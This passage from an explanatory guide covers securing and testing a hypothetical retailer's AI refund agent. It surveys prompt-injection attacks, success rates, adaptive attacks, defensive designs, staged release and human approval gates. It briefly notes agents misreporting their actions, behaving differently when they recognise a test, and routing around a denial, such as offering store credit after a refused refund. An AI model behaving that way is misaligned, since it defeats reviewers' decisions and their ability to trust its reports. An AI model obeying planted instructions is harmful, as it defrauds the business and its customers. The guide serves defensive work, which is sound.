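The refund agent's permissions limit what a fraudster could do by taking control of it. Within those limits, a hijacked agent's requests look legitimate because each carries a valid token. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't by itself show which actions someone has authorised. The retailer therefore also needs defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

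### Why models follow planted instructions

Databases have a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for a name, for example, and badly written software runs them as part of its own query. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command before adding the user's text, so the database can't treat that text as a command.

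*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains why the same repair doesn't work inside a language model. A database language has a grammar, so software can tell commands from data. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the customer's email and the results from its tools as one stream of text, and it is trained to follow instructions wherever they appear. A developer can put labels around the email, but the labels are also text, and the model may still follow instructions in the email.

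The agent also can't ignore every instruction in an email, because the retailer wants it to act on some requests from outsiders, such as "Please refund my lamp". The model has to judge which requests to follow, and a fraudster needs it to be wrong only once. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, writes that preventing prompt injection is "impossible in the general case", although developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks.

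### Training and filters

Model developers train models to resist planted instructions, and agent developers add filters that scan incoming text for them. These defences are easy to add and usually don't stop the agent from doing its job. VentureBeat reports that an automated attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, and that added safeguards reduced this to 2.09%.

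That is a useful reduction, but an attacker can usually try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests of an older model by Gray Swan, an AI security testing company. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and rarely in others, even after many attempts. The retailer can't tell from an average which kind of scenario its own agent resembles.

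### How often attacks succeed

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the largest public test of agents up to that time, which ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, and participants didn't know which model they were attacking. Every model failed repeatedly. Attacks hidden in outside content succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Counted by attempt instead of by session, the overall success rate was 3.4%, or roughly 62,000 successes.

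The organisers then selected 4,700 of the attacks and ran them against 19 models. With ten tries per job, most models broke their rules in nearly every job. More capable models were not consistently safer.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which attackers had a harder task. They could plant text only in outside content, such as an email or a code file. In most scenarios they had to trigger a particular harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final message. In about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted.

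The participants could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. Other attackers may not know more than the participants did, but they can be more skilled. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and tested it on a replica of this competition with GPT-5.1 as the target. It found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

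More recent models do better, though the gaps between them are large. Schneier's post includes these results from July 2026, which appear to be Anthropic's own:

| Model | Success rate within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

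OpenAI's tests rank its three models in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded an average of 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attacks on Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time. A retailer choosing among them could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which company's test it read. Both companies have since released newer models, and these figures don't apply to them.

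The hypothetical refund agent handles 2,000 requests a week. If one email in a hundred contained an attack and 3.77% of those attacks worked, the agent would be hijacked about three times a month. A fraudster who sent fifteen emails for free would have a better than 3.77% chance that at least one worked.

Gray Swan has continued the competition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in April, June, July and August 2026, and a three-week bug bounty that pays people to attack production agent harnesses. Attacking the harness along with the model should give deployers a better idea of how well a finished agent would resist attacks.

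### Why a defence can beat known attacks and fail against new ones

Much of the research on defences uses AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office work. While working on a user's task, the agent comes across text that tries to redirect it to an attacker's task. Researchers record how often it completes each one.

Testing an agent against a fixed set of attacks can understate how easily it can be hijacked. CAISI, the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, published an early demonstration of this in January 2025, in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The best existing attack on an agent running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks for that model using some office tasks and tried them on others they had held back, where the best new attack succeeded 81% of the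 time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings tested.

The model is long out of date, but the reason for the jump still applies. A developer who tests a defence against published attacks learns only whether it stops those attacks. A real attacker can study the defence and look for wording that gets past it. Narisetty and colleagues describe how Nasr and colleagues did this to twelve published defences, most of which had been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The new attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, and human attackers reached a 100% success rate.

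Old attacks may also be weak because they were developed against vulnerable models. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their competition against other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models. A test made up mostly of attacks on vulnerable models would therefore make a stronger model look almost immune.

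### Keeping three abilities apart

A stronger approach assumes that some attacks will get through and limits what they can accomplish. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) identifies three properties that are dangerous in combination:

- The agent processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these in one session unless a person supervises it or something equally reliable checks its actions. For example, an email assistant might receive a message with hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The attack fails if the assistant reads only trusted senders, if the inbox holds nothing private, or if the assistant can write only to people the user trusts.

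An agent can sometimes switch from one pair of capabilities to another. A research agent could browse the web, then permanently lose its outside connections before opening company files. Planted text from the web might still distort its answer, but it couldn't make the agent send the files to anyone.

The refund agent has all three properties. It couldn't serve most customers if it read only messages from trusted senders, and it couldn't check a claim without the order database. Having a clerk approve every refund and reply would satisfy the rule but take too much staff time. The remaining option is "something equally reliable", which for refunds could be ordinary software.

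Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes and that a user may approve a harmful action without reading it. The rule also leaves a gap when agents keep notes. An agent might save a sentence from a malicious web page on Monday, then open private files on Tuesday with that sentence back in its working text, even though each session on its own followed the rule.

### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

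*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from a stricter principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

| Design | How it works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. | It can't handle requests the developer didn't foresee. |
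| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads outside content. | It can't change course because of what it finds. |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. | The job has to divide into separate pieces. |
| Dual model | One model has tools but never sees untrusted text. Another reads the text but has no tools. | The model in charge has to plan without seeing the content. |
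| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the whole job, and software runs it on the untrusted data. | The program has to allow for every case in advance. |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message once it has turned it into a query. | The reply can't draw on details that the query left out. |

Some of these designs leave gaps. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. The assistant plans to read the calendar and then email the boss at a fixed address. Hidden text in a calendar entry can't add another recipient, but it can still change what the email says.

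CaMeL, a system Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses part of this gap. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it labels every value with its origin and who may read it. An ordinary software interpreter checks the labels before each tool call. If the retailer required refund amounts to come from the order database, the interpreter would block an amount taken from an email, however persuasive the email was.

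On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks while under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it was meant to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text. For a payment system, losing about one completed task in twelve may be acceptable.

CaMeL's designers acknowledge that it doesn't stop planted text from producing a misleading summary, and they found that private information can leak indirectly. For example, if a program fails only when a secret has a certain value, someone who sees the failure learns something about the secret. They also note that the labels have to be right. If a user pastes in text from a malicious website, the system may label it as coming from the trusted user.

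Many useful tasks don't fit this approach neatly. When someone asks an agent to add meeting requests from their email to their calendar, for example, untrusted text has to influence what the agent does. CaMeL asks the user to confirm such actions, which brings back the problem of people approving things without reading them.

Narisetty and colleagues point out that most tests of these designs have used fixed attacks, the method that made the earlier defences look strong. They ran a small test on Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do. Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written to fool the model that sets Progent's rules succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

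Progent reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 45.2% to 27.1% and increased the number of model calls per task about 15-fold. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) notes that defences which reduce attacks often reduce completed work too, which makes them hard to compare. With Progent, successful attacks fell by 84% and completed tasks by 40%, so it did more than make the agent less active.

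The test is still weak evidence, because it used one small model and the special attack may have been a poor one. Narisetty and colleagues also work for a company that builds its security tools on this kind of design, and their paper hasn't been peer-reviewed. The best argument for these designs is that an attacker who has fooled the model still has to get past software that doesn't interpret the email.

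### Tools, connectors, skills and memory

Planted instructions can also come from the agent's own components. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. A connector built on it gives the model a written description of each tool. Someone who controls the connector can put instructions in that description, and the model reads them before the agent has used the tool. Meta warns against connecting agents to new tools blindly, and suggests labeling each tool with which of the three dangerous properties it involves, so that a developer's policy can block it or ask for approval.

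Add-on skills need even more care. A skill is a package of instructions, and often scripts, that shows an agent how to do a particular job. The agent is supposed to follow those instructions, so anyone who can edit a skill can direct the agent, and a filter that looks for instructions won't help.

Suppose the retailer wants a connector that tracks parcels. Before installing it, someone should find out who maintains it, read its code and descriptions, and run it in a sandbox with made-up orders to see where it sends data. The retailer should then pin the reviewed version by recording a fingerprint of the files, which changes if anyone alters them, and having the harness refuse to load files that don't match. Each new version needs a new review, which is usually quicker because the reviewer can concentrate on the lines that changed. Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to check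 for updates regularly.

Pinning is less effective for a connector that runs on its supplier's servers, because the supplier can alter the program without changing any of the retailer's files. The retailer can still restrict the exchange, for example by sending only the tracking number and accepting only a date and the status "in transit", "delivered" or "lost". A compromised connector could then return a false status or date but couldn't send the model a written message.

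Companies have no settled method for managing such connections across the whole organization. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank areas of AI security by importance, and frameworks for controlling and auditing how agents deal with outside systems came third.

Stored memory can prolong the effects of a single successful attack. If an agent saves "a supervisor approves refunds for this customer" from a malicious email without recording where it came from, it may later mistake the sentence for its own note. Summaries can make this worse by dropping the source of a claim. Narisetty and colleagues therefore treat stored memory as untrusted.

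An agent that needs memory should record the source and date of every note, so that the deployer can delete everything that came from a bad source. Notes should also expire. The refund agent doesn't need memory, because it can look up earlier refunds in the order database, which only the retailer's own software can change.

### Redesigning the refund agent

The retailer's permissions already restrict refunds to the original card and to an amount that ordinary software calculates. But the model that reads the customer's email still calls the tools, so planted text could steer it within those limits. A safer version would separate the two jobs:

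1. Ordinary software matches the sender's address to an order and lists the items in it.
2. A model with no tools reads the email and fills in a form with two fields. It chooses an item from the list and a reason, which can be "broken", "never arrived", "wrong item" or "other".
3. Ordinary software checks the form. If an entry isn't on the lists, or the reason is "other", a clerk takes over.
4. The software checks the delivery record and any earlier refund, applies the retailer's rules, and looks up the price the customer paid.
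5. The payment system refunds that amount to the original card, subject to the existing caps.
6. The mail system sends a standard reply, filled in from the order database, to the address on the order.

No wording from the email gets past the second step. A fraudster's hidden claim that a supervisor has approved $500 has no effect on the payment, because the form has no field for an amount, a card or an approval. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a similar design for a furniture retailer's chatbot, which would delete the customer's message after turning it into a query.

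An email can still influence which item and reason the model chooses. Planted text might get the model to report the most expensive item in the order as broken, but a customer could get the same result by lying. The retailer therefore needs the checks it would use against any dishonest customer, such as requiring a photograph for expensive claims and limiting claims per household. Clerks should see the original email instead of an AI summary, since planted text could distort the summary and lead them to approve a false claim.

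The redesign also makes the system less flexible. If 8% of emails don't fit the form (another invented figure, like the others here), clerks get an extra 160 requests a week. At six minutes each and $25 an hour, those take 16 hours and cost $400 a week. The model also no longer chooses any actions, so the system is barely an agent. That is acceptable for repetitive refunds, but an agent with the same restriction couldn't investigate why sales fell in March.

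The retailer should still have people attack the new version, with full knowledge of how it works. They should look for payments to the wrong card, wrong amounts and replies to the wrong address, and confirm each result in the payment and mail records, because a hijacked agent may misreport what it did. CAISI recommends repeating each attack and reporting results separately for each kind of harm, since an average can hide a rare but disastrous one. If 300 varied attacks all fail, the success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below about 1%, but the result is weak evidence about attacks nobody thought to try. The retailer should repeat the exercise whenever it changes the model or a connector.

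The steps after the form are much easier to test. An order with five items and four possible reasons allows only 20 valid forms, so testers can submit every one and check where the money goes.

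## Testing before release and widening use in stages

The retailer can check every valid form but not every possible email, because customers can describe a broken lamp in endless ways. The model may also fill in the form differently when it reads the same email twice. Tests of the model can therefore only estimate how often it fails.

### Testing the whole job

A developer can test a model on its own by asking it a question and marking the answer. An agent may take dozens of actions before it finishes, and its last message may not match what it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore separates the transcript, a record of everything that happened in a run, from the outcome, the state of the outside systems afterwards. If an agent reports booking a flight, the tester should look for the reservation in the database.

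In the January 2026 version of its framework, IMDA recommends testing whether an agent completes the task, follows the organisation's policies, uses its tools correctly and copes with errors. The test environment should mirror the live one as closely as possible, without giving the agent premature access to tools that affect the real world. For the refund agent, that means a copy of the order database and a dummy payment system that records payments without making them. The dummy system should also fail sometimes, for example by accepting a payment and losing the confirmation, so that the tester can see whether the agent pays again.

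Each trial needs a fresh copy of the test environment. If the agent refunds a lamp in one trial and the next trial uses the same database, the payment system will correctly refuse a second refund, and the tester may record a failure that the agent didn't cause. Data left over from earlier trials can also make results look too good. Anthropic found that Claude had an unfair advantage on some internal tests because it had examined the code history from earlier trials.

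The test cases should include claims the retailer ought to reject, since an agent that paid every claim would get a perfect score on a test containing only genuine ones. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. That is enough to notice large problems early in development, but far too few to show that serious failures are rare.

### Marking the results

Ordinary code can do much of the marking, such as comparing a refund with the price in the order database and confirming that the reply went to the right address. These checks are cheap and consistent, but they may reject a good answer in an unexpected form. An AI judge can assess whether a reply explained the decision clearly, but its verdicts vary and someone has to compare them with an expert's. People judge difficult cases best, but they are the slowest and most expensive option. Anthropic recommends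 using code where possible, AI judges where necessary, and people sparingly to check the rest.

Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent combines code with an AI judge. The code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, paid no more than $100, sent a confirmation and finished within ten turns. The AI judge assesses whether the agent showed empathy, explained the result and relied on the actual refund policy.

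Testers differ on how closely to check the steps an agent takes. IMDA recommends testing whether the agent calls tools in the right order. Anthropic found that requiring an exact sequence makes tests too rigid, because agents often find valid approaches that the designers didn't expect. The retailer can require the steps that protect someone, such as the identity check, and leave the others open, but it should still record the steps the agent takes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an agent whose actions vary from run to run is harder to audit and can fail in different ways, even if its success rate stays the same.

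Faulty grading can greatly distort a test result. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. With those faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Testers can catch such faults early by writing a correct solution for each task and confirming that the grader accepts it.

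### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If an agent has probability p of completing a task on each attempt, then over k attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success every time = p^k

Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds every time. If the attempts are independent, an agent with a 75% success rate has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts but only a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. A programmer who can try several solutions and keep one that works may care mainly about pass@k. A retailer needs the agent to work for every customer, so pass^k is the better guide.

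Testers can estimate both pass@k and pass^k from more than k runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the method for pass@k, which averages over every group of k runs. Ten runs contain 120 different groups of three. If six of the ten runs succeeded, only four groups contain no success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 97%. Twenty groups contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 17%.

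Even current agents that can complete a task often fail to do so every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports on 507 business tasks that agents attempted 20 times each. The agent using Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of tasks, but its estimated rate of succeeding all 20 times was 17.60%. The highest such rate was 47.53%, for Claude Opus 5. On the coding tasks in *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores were two to three times lower when agents had to succeed in all three trials instead of at least one.

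GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on the business tasks by average success rate (58.31%), but second by the share of tasks it completed in all 20 attempts (46.89%). With a 58.31% chance of success on every task, it would have completed almost none of them 20 times in a row, so it must have been dependable on a little under half the tasks and poor on most of the others. This is useful to a deployer, who can find out which tasks the agent does dependably and give it only those.

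Agents can also fail consistently. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) sorts analytical tasks into "go", "divert" and "stop" tiers. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents got nothing right on all three attempts, and the best managed about 11%. Claude Sonnet 5 was steadier on "stop" tasks than on "go" tasks, while GLM-5.3-Flash was the reverse. A single score for the refund agent could hide poor results on the claims it should pass to a clerk. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting each measure separately and setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs, so that a disappointing score can't influence them.

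### What a clean test can prove

Suppose the retailer defines a serious failure as refunding an item the customer never mentioned or disclosing another customer's details. It runs 300 trials and sees none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

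For 300 trials, the upper limit on the rate of serious failures is about 1%. The hypothetical refund agent handles 2,000 requests a week, so the result is still consistent with up to about 20 serious failures a week.

| Trials with no serious failure | 95% upper limit on the rate | Serious failures this allows in 2,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 190 a week |
| 300 | 1% | 20 a week |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 a week |
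| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 10 a year |

Establishing a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many trials without a serious failure. The true rate may be well below the limit, but the retailer can't assume so. An agent that had a serious failure once in 200 requests, or ten times a week, would still have a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without one.

One failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. To bring it back below 1%, the retailer would need 473 trials in total with no second failure. If it changes the agent to fix the fault, it should restart the count with new cases, since the old results came from a different agent.

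The calculation assumes independent trials on cases that represent real requests. Running 30 emails ten times each also makes 300 trials, but if failures depend mainly on the email, the retailer has tested only 30 situations and the limit is closer to 9.5%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* accounts for this by treating each task and its 20 runs as a unit, which gives GPT-5.2's average score of 46% a margin of error of about 3.2 percentage points. Treating all 10,140 runs as independent would have reduced it to about one point. The retailer should therefore spend most of its trials on different emails and repeat a smaller number to measure consistency.

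The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every serious failure. If an AI judge catches only 80% of them, 300 clean trials support a limit of about 1.25% instead of 1%. Neither limit applies to attacks, because attackers choose the emails most likely to work.

The retailer can assemble 3,000 trials from about ten days of old email. A company whose agent does 50 unusual jobs a year can't assemble nearly that many, so it has to rely more on limiting what the agent can do.

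### What developers disclose

A retailer that buys an agent may not be able to tell from published information whether the developer has already done this work. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked for published information on 30 prominent general-purpose agents as of December 31, 2025. They recorded 45 items for each agent, eight of them about safety. They found no published information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%).

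Only four of the 30 agents had a system card, a report on a system's risks and tests, that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information on outside testing for 23. They found results from tests of ability for nine, often without matching information on safety.

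The gaps were widest for business workflow agents, the products a retailer would be most likely to buy. These agents had no information for 66% of their safety entries, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. HubSpot, for example, reports that its Breeze agents underwent a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, but does not publish the method or results.

An empty entry doesn't prove that a developer did no testing. Staufer and colleagues used only public documents in English and Mandarin, ran no tests themselves and left out agents built for a single field. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, and only four gave substantive replies. Developers may also have published more since the end of 2025.

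A buyer can ask privately for the most useful missing details: the number of trials, the definition of a failure, and the exact model, harness and tools tested. Staufer and colleagues warn that results for the model alone could give false assurance, because an agent's risks also depend on its tools and autonomy.

### Where tests mislead

Even a large test covers only the conditions the tester thought to include. A test on ten days of email from March, for example, won't show how an agent handles the Christmas rush. The customers who sent those old emails also thought they were writing to a clerk. Some people will write differently, or ask for things they aren't entitled to, once they know that software decides.

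Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend varying the test conditions, including timing and whether other agents are present. The retailer's redesign makes tests harder to recognise, because the model that reads the email has no tools and receives the same text in a test as in live work. An agent that can explore a whole computer gets many more clues that it is being tested, such as a customer database with only a dozen names.

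Tests can do harm too, as the breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic showed. A retailer could cause a smaller accident by replaying 3,000 old emails with the live mail system connected, sending thousands of customers a second reply. Before the first trial, someone should confirm that the test copy is offline and holds no working credentials.

### Releasing the agent in stages

Because tests leave these gaps, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend deploying agents in phases, gradually increasing their access and autonomy. IMDA suggests starting with experienced users, a few trusted tools or lower-risk internal systems. A release of the refund agent might go as follows (all the thresholds are invented).

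| Stage | What the agent does | Conditions for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Processes 3,000 past requests in the test copy | No serious failure and no more than 47 wrong decisions |
| Suggestions only | Reads live requests for two weeks; clerks make every decision | No serious failure, and wrong decisions still clearly below 2% |
| Small refunds with approval | Prepares refunds of up to $40 for two weeks; a clerk approves each one | Payment and mail records match what the clerks approved |
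| Small refunds alone | Pays up to $40 without approval for a month, under a $5,000 daily cap | No serious failure in 300 randomly chosen payments that clerks check |
| Full authority | Pays up to $500 under the $20,000 daily cap | Regular review by the owner |

The limit of 47 comes from the retailer's earlier estimate that it could still profit with 40 wrong refunds in 2,000 requests, or 2%. In 3,000 trials, an agent with exactly that error rate would make 60 mistakes on average, so it would pass a limit of 60 about half the time. If an agent makes 47 or fewer mistakes, the retailer can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below 2%.

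During the second stage, clerks should decide each claim before they see the agent's suggestion. Otherwise they may simply agree with it, and the comparison will make the agent look better than it is. When a clerk and the agent disagree, a senior clerk should check the claim, because the agent will sometimes be right.

Good results at one stage are evidence only about the kind of work the agent did at that stage. Expensive claims may attract more fraud than $20 ones, so a month of small refunds without problems is weak evidence that the agent can handle larger claims. The retailer could keep requiring approval for claims above $200 during the agent's first month of full authority.

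If the agent would save $5,500 a week, as in the earlier example, delaying full use for four weeks of suggestions and approvals could cost the retailer up to $22,000 in lost savings. That is easy to justify for an agent that can pay out $20,000 in a day, but much harder for one that only sorts messages into folders.

A team can repair or restrict an agent that tests poorly instead of abandoning the project. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed framework for judging whether agents are ready for use, includes both options among its possible decisions. If the refund agent handles broken items well but missing parcels badly, the retailer could release it only for broken items.

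The retailer should also decide beforehand what will move the agent back:

- After any serious failure, it returns to suggestions only until someone has found and fixed the cause.
- If clerks' checks show that wrong decisions have risen above 2%, it goes back one stage.
- If records are missing, so that nobody can tell how the agent is doing, refunds need approval until the records are complete.

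A single serious failure doesn't prove that the agent has become worse, since even 3,000 clean trials are consistent with two such failures a week. But the failure may have a cause that will soon affect many more customers, such as a new product with a confusing name, so it makes sense to move the agent back to an earlier stage first and investigate afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, so that the response doesn't depend on a manager being available.

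### Changes that require a new test

Test results apply to a particular combination of model, harness, instructions and tools. Anthropic advises running automated tests on every change to an agent and every model upgrade. The amount of testing can depend on the change:

- A new model calls for another full replay and a period of suggestions only.
- A new tool or permission calls for a fresh risk assessment, plus tests of whether the agent uses the tool when it shouldn't.
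- New instructions call for a full replay, even if only one sentence has changed, because models can be sensitive to wording.
- A new refund policy means correcting the expected answers first. Otherwise the test will reward the agent for following the old policy.

An update can make some of the agent's decisions worse without lowering its average score. If results improve on broken items and worsen by the same amount on missing parcels, the overall score stays at 95%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares the number of successes on each task before and after a change, which can show that a task has dropped from ten successes in ten runs to six. The retailer should make this comparison for each type of claim as well as in total.

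Some changes happen without the retailer doing anything, such as when a developer updates a model that the agent reaches over the internet or a carrier redesigns its tracking page. The retailer can ask for a fixed model version where the developer offers one, and run a few dozen standard cases every night. Anthropic calls these regression tests and expects an agent to pass nearly all of them, so even a small drop in the pass rate is a reason to look for what has changed.

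## Human approval and supervision

Some failures will appear only after release, so companies also have people supervise agents while they run. The best-known method is the approval gate, a point at which an agent must stop until a person allows the next action. A gate prevents harm only if that person notices the problem, and a person who has to check every action may soon stop checking most of them.

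### Forms of supervision

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that software developers supervise agents in at least four ways: they set limits beforehand, plan the work with the agent, watch it run and review the result. A company can also use a second AI system to decide what a person needs to see.

Approving each action works best when a single step is visibly wrong. A clerk who sees a $400 refund for a $40 lamp can stop it. Harm that builds up over several steps is harder to spot. A $20 goodwill payment looks harmless even if it is the tenth to the same household that month. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests an approval screen that links each request to earlier actions and their combined consequence, in this example $200 in payments.

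A person can instead approve the agent's plan once, before it starts. This catches misunderstandings of the job, such as an agent planning to change prices when it was asked why sales fell in March. IMDA suggests letting the reviewer edit a plan as well as accept or reject it. But a plan that ends with "reply to the customer" doesn't show the wording of the reply, and the agent may depart from the plan partway through.

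Live monitoring can reveal that an agent has strayed from its task or keeps repeating a failed step. OpenAI's system card for Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, describes a "watch mode" in which the user must actively supervise the agent on sensitive sites such as email. Constant supervision is expensive when an agent runs continuously. For example, someone would have to watch an agent that handles refunds around the clock for 168 hours a week, though nothing would be going wrong for most of that time.

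Reviewing a sample of the agent's actions afterwards can show how often the agent is wrong and whether its mistakes have something in common, such as a product with a confusing name. Because this review happens too late to stop a payment, it suits actions that the retailer can reverse or whose losses it can afford.

An AI screener reads every proposed action and sends only the doubtful ones to a person. It can work at any hour and at any volume, but planted text that fools the agent may fool the screener too, especially if both use the same model. No person sees the harmful actions it wrongly approves. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this kind of screening as the only approach claimed to offer both strong security and few interruptions, and reports that no product had adopted it. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, comes close. According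 to IMDA, it can ask for fresh approval of a suspicious command even if the user has already allowed similar ones.

### When an agent should stop and ask

IMDA recommends considering approval gates in four situations:

- **High stakes:** the action edits sensitive data, makes a final decision in a field such as healthcare, or could create legal liability.
- **Irreversibility:** the agent is about to delete data permanently, send a message or make a payment.
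- **Unusual behaviour:** the agent opens a database outside its job, or picks a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- **Limits set by the user:** someone wants to approve purchases above a certain amount, for example.

A developer can list high-stakes and irreversible actions before release. Unusual behaviour is harder to list in advance, because software can recognise it only by comparing it with what the agent normally does. If an agent that usually refunds ten broken lamps a week refunds fifty in one night, each refund may look fine on its own even though the total is unusual.

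An approval request should be short and make the risk clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that asks to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language, including any side effects. A clerk reviewing a doubtful refund should see the customer's own email, the price paid, the carrier's record and any earlier refunds. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

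The retailer also needs a rule for when nobody answers an approval request. IMDA recommends denying the action by default, so a refund that needs approval at 3 a.m. should wait until morning.

*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that when a person denies a request, agents tend to look for another way to get the same result. This is useful if the person objected only to the method. But a clerk might refuse a $60 card refund because the claim looks false, and the agent might then offer $60 in store credit. The agent would have stayed within its permissions while defeating the purpose of the refusal. The clerk should therefore be able to reject the claim itself as well as the card refund.

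### Approval fatigue

People who see many approval requests tend to grant them without looking, a habit called approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 user reports of agents damaging files. The user's review, or lack of one, contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of these cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Because every report describes damage, the figures can't show how often automatic approval leads to it.

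When CAISI consulted on agent security in early 2026, Perplexity and Anthropic both identified approval fatigue as a core weakness, and Microsoft argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. All three companies sell agents, so they have a commercial interest in fewer interruptions.

Google DeepMind researchers warn in *AI Agent Traps* (2026) that attackers could exploit reviewers' fatigue. A fraudster might send the retailer fifty unusual but genuine-looking claims so that a clerk is approving them by reflex when the expensive one arrives.

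The largest dataset on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic measured how often Claude Code users switched to automatic approval instead of answering permission prompts, and how often they interrupted a "turn", the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
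| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

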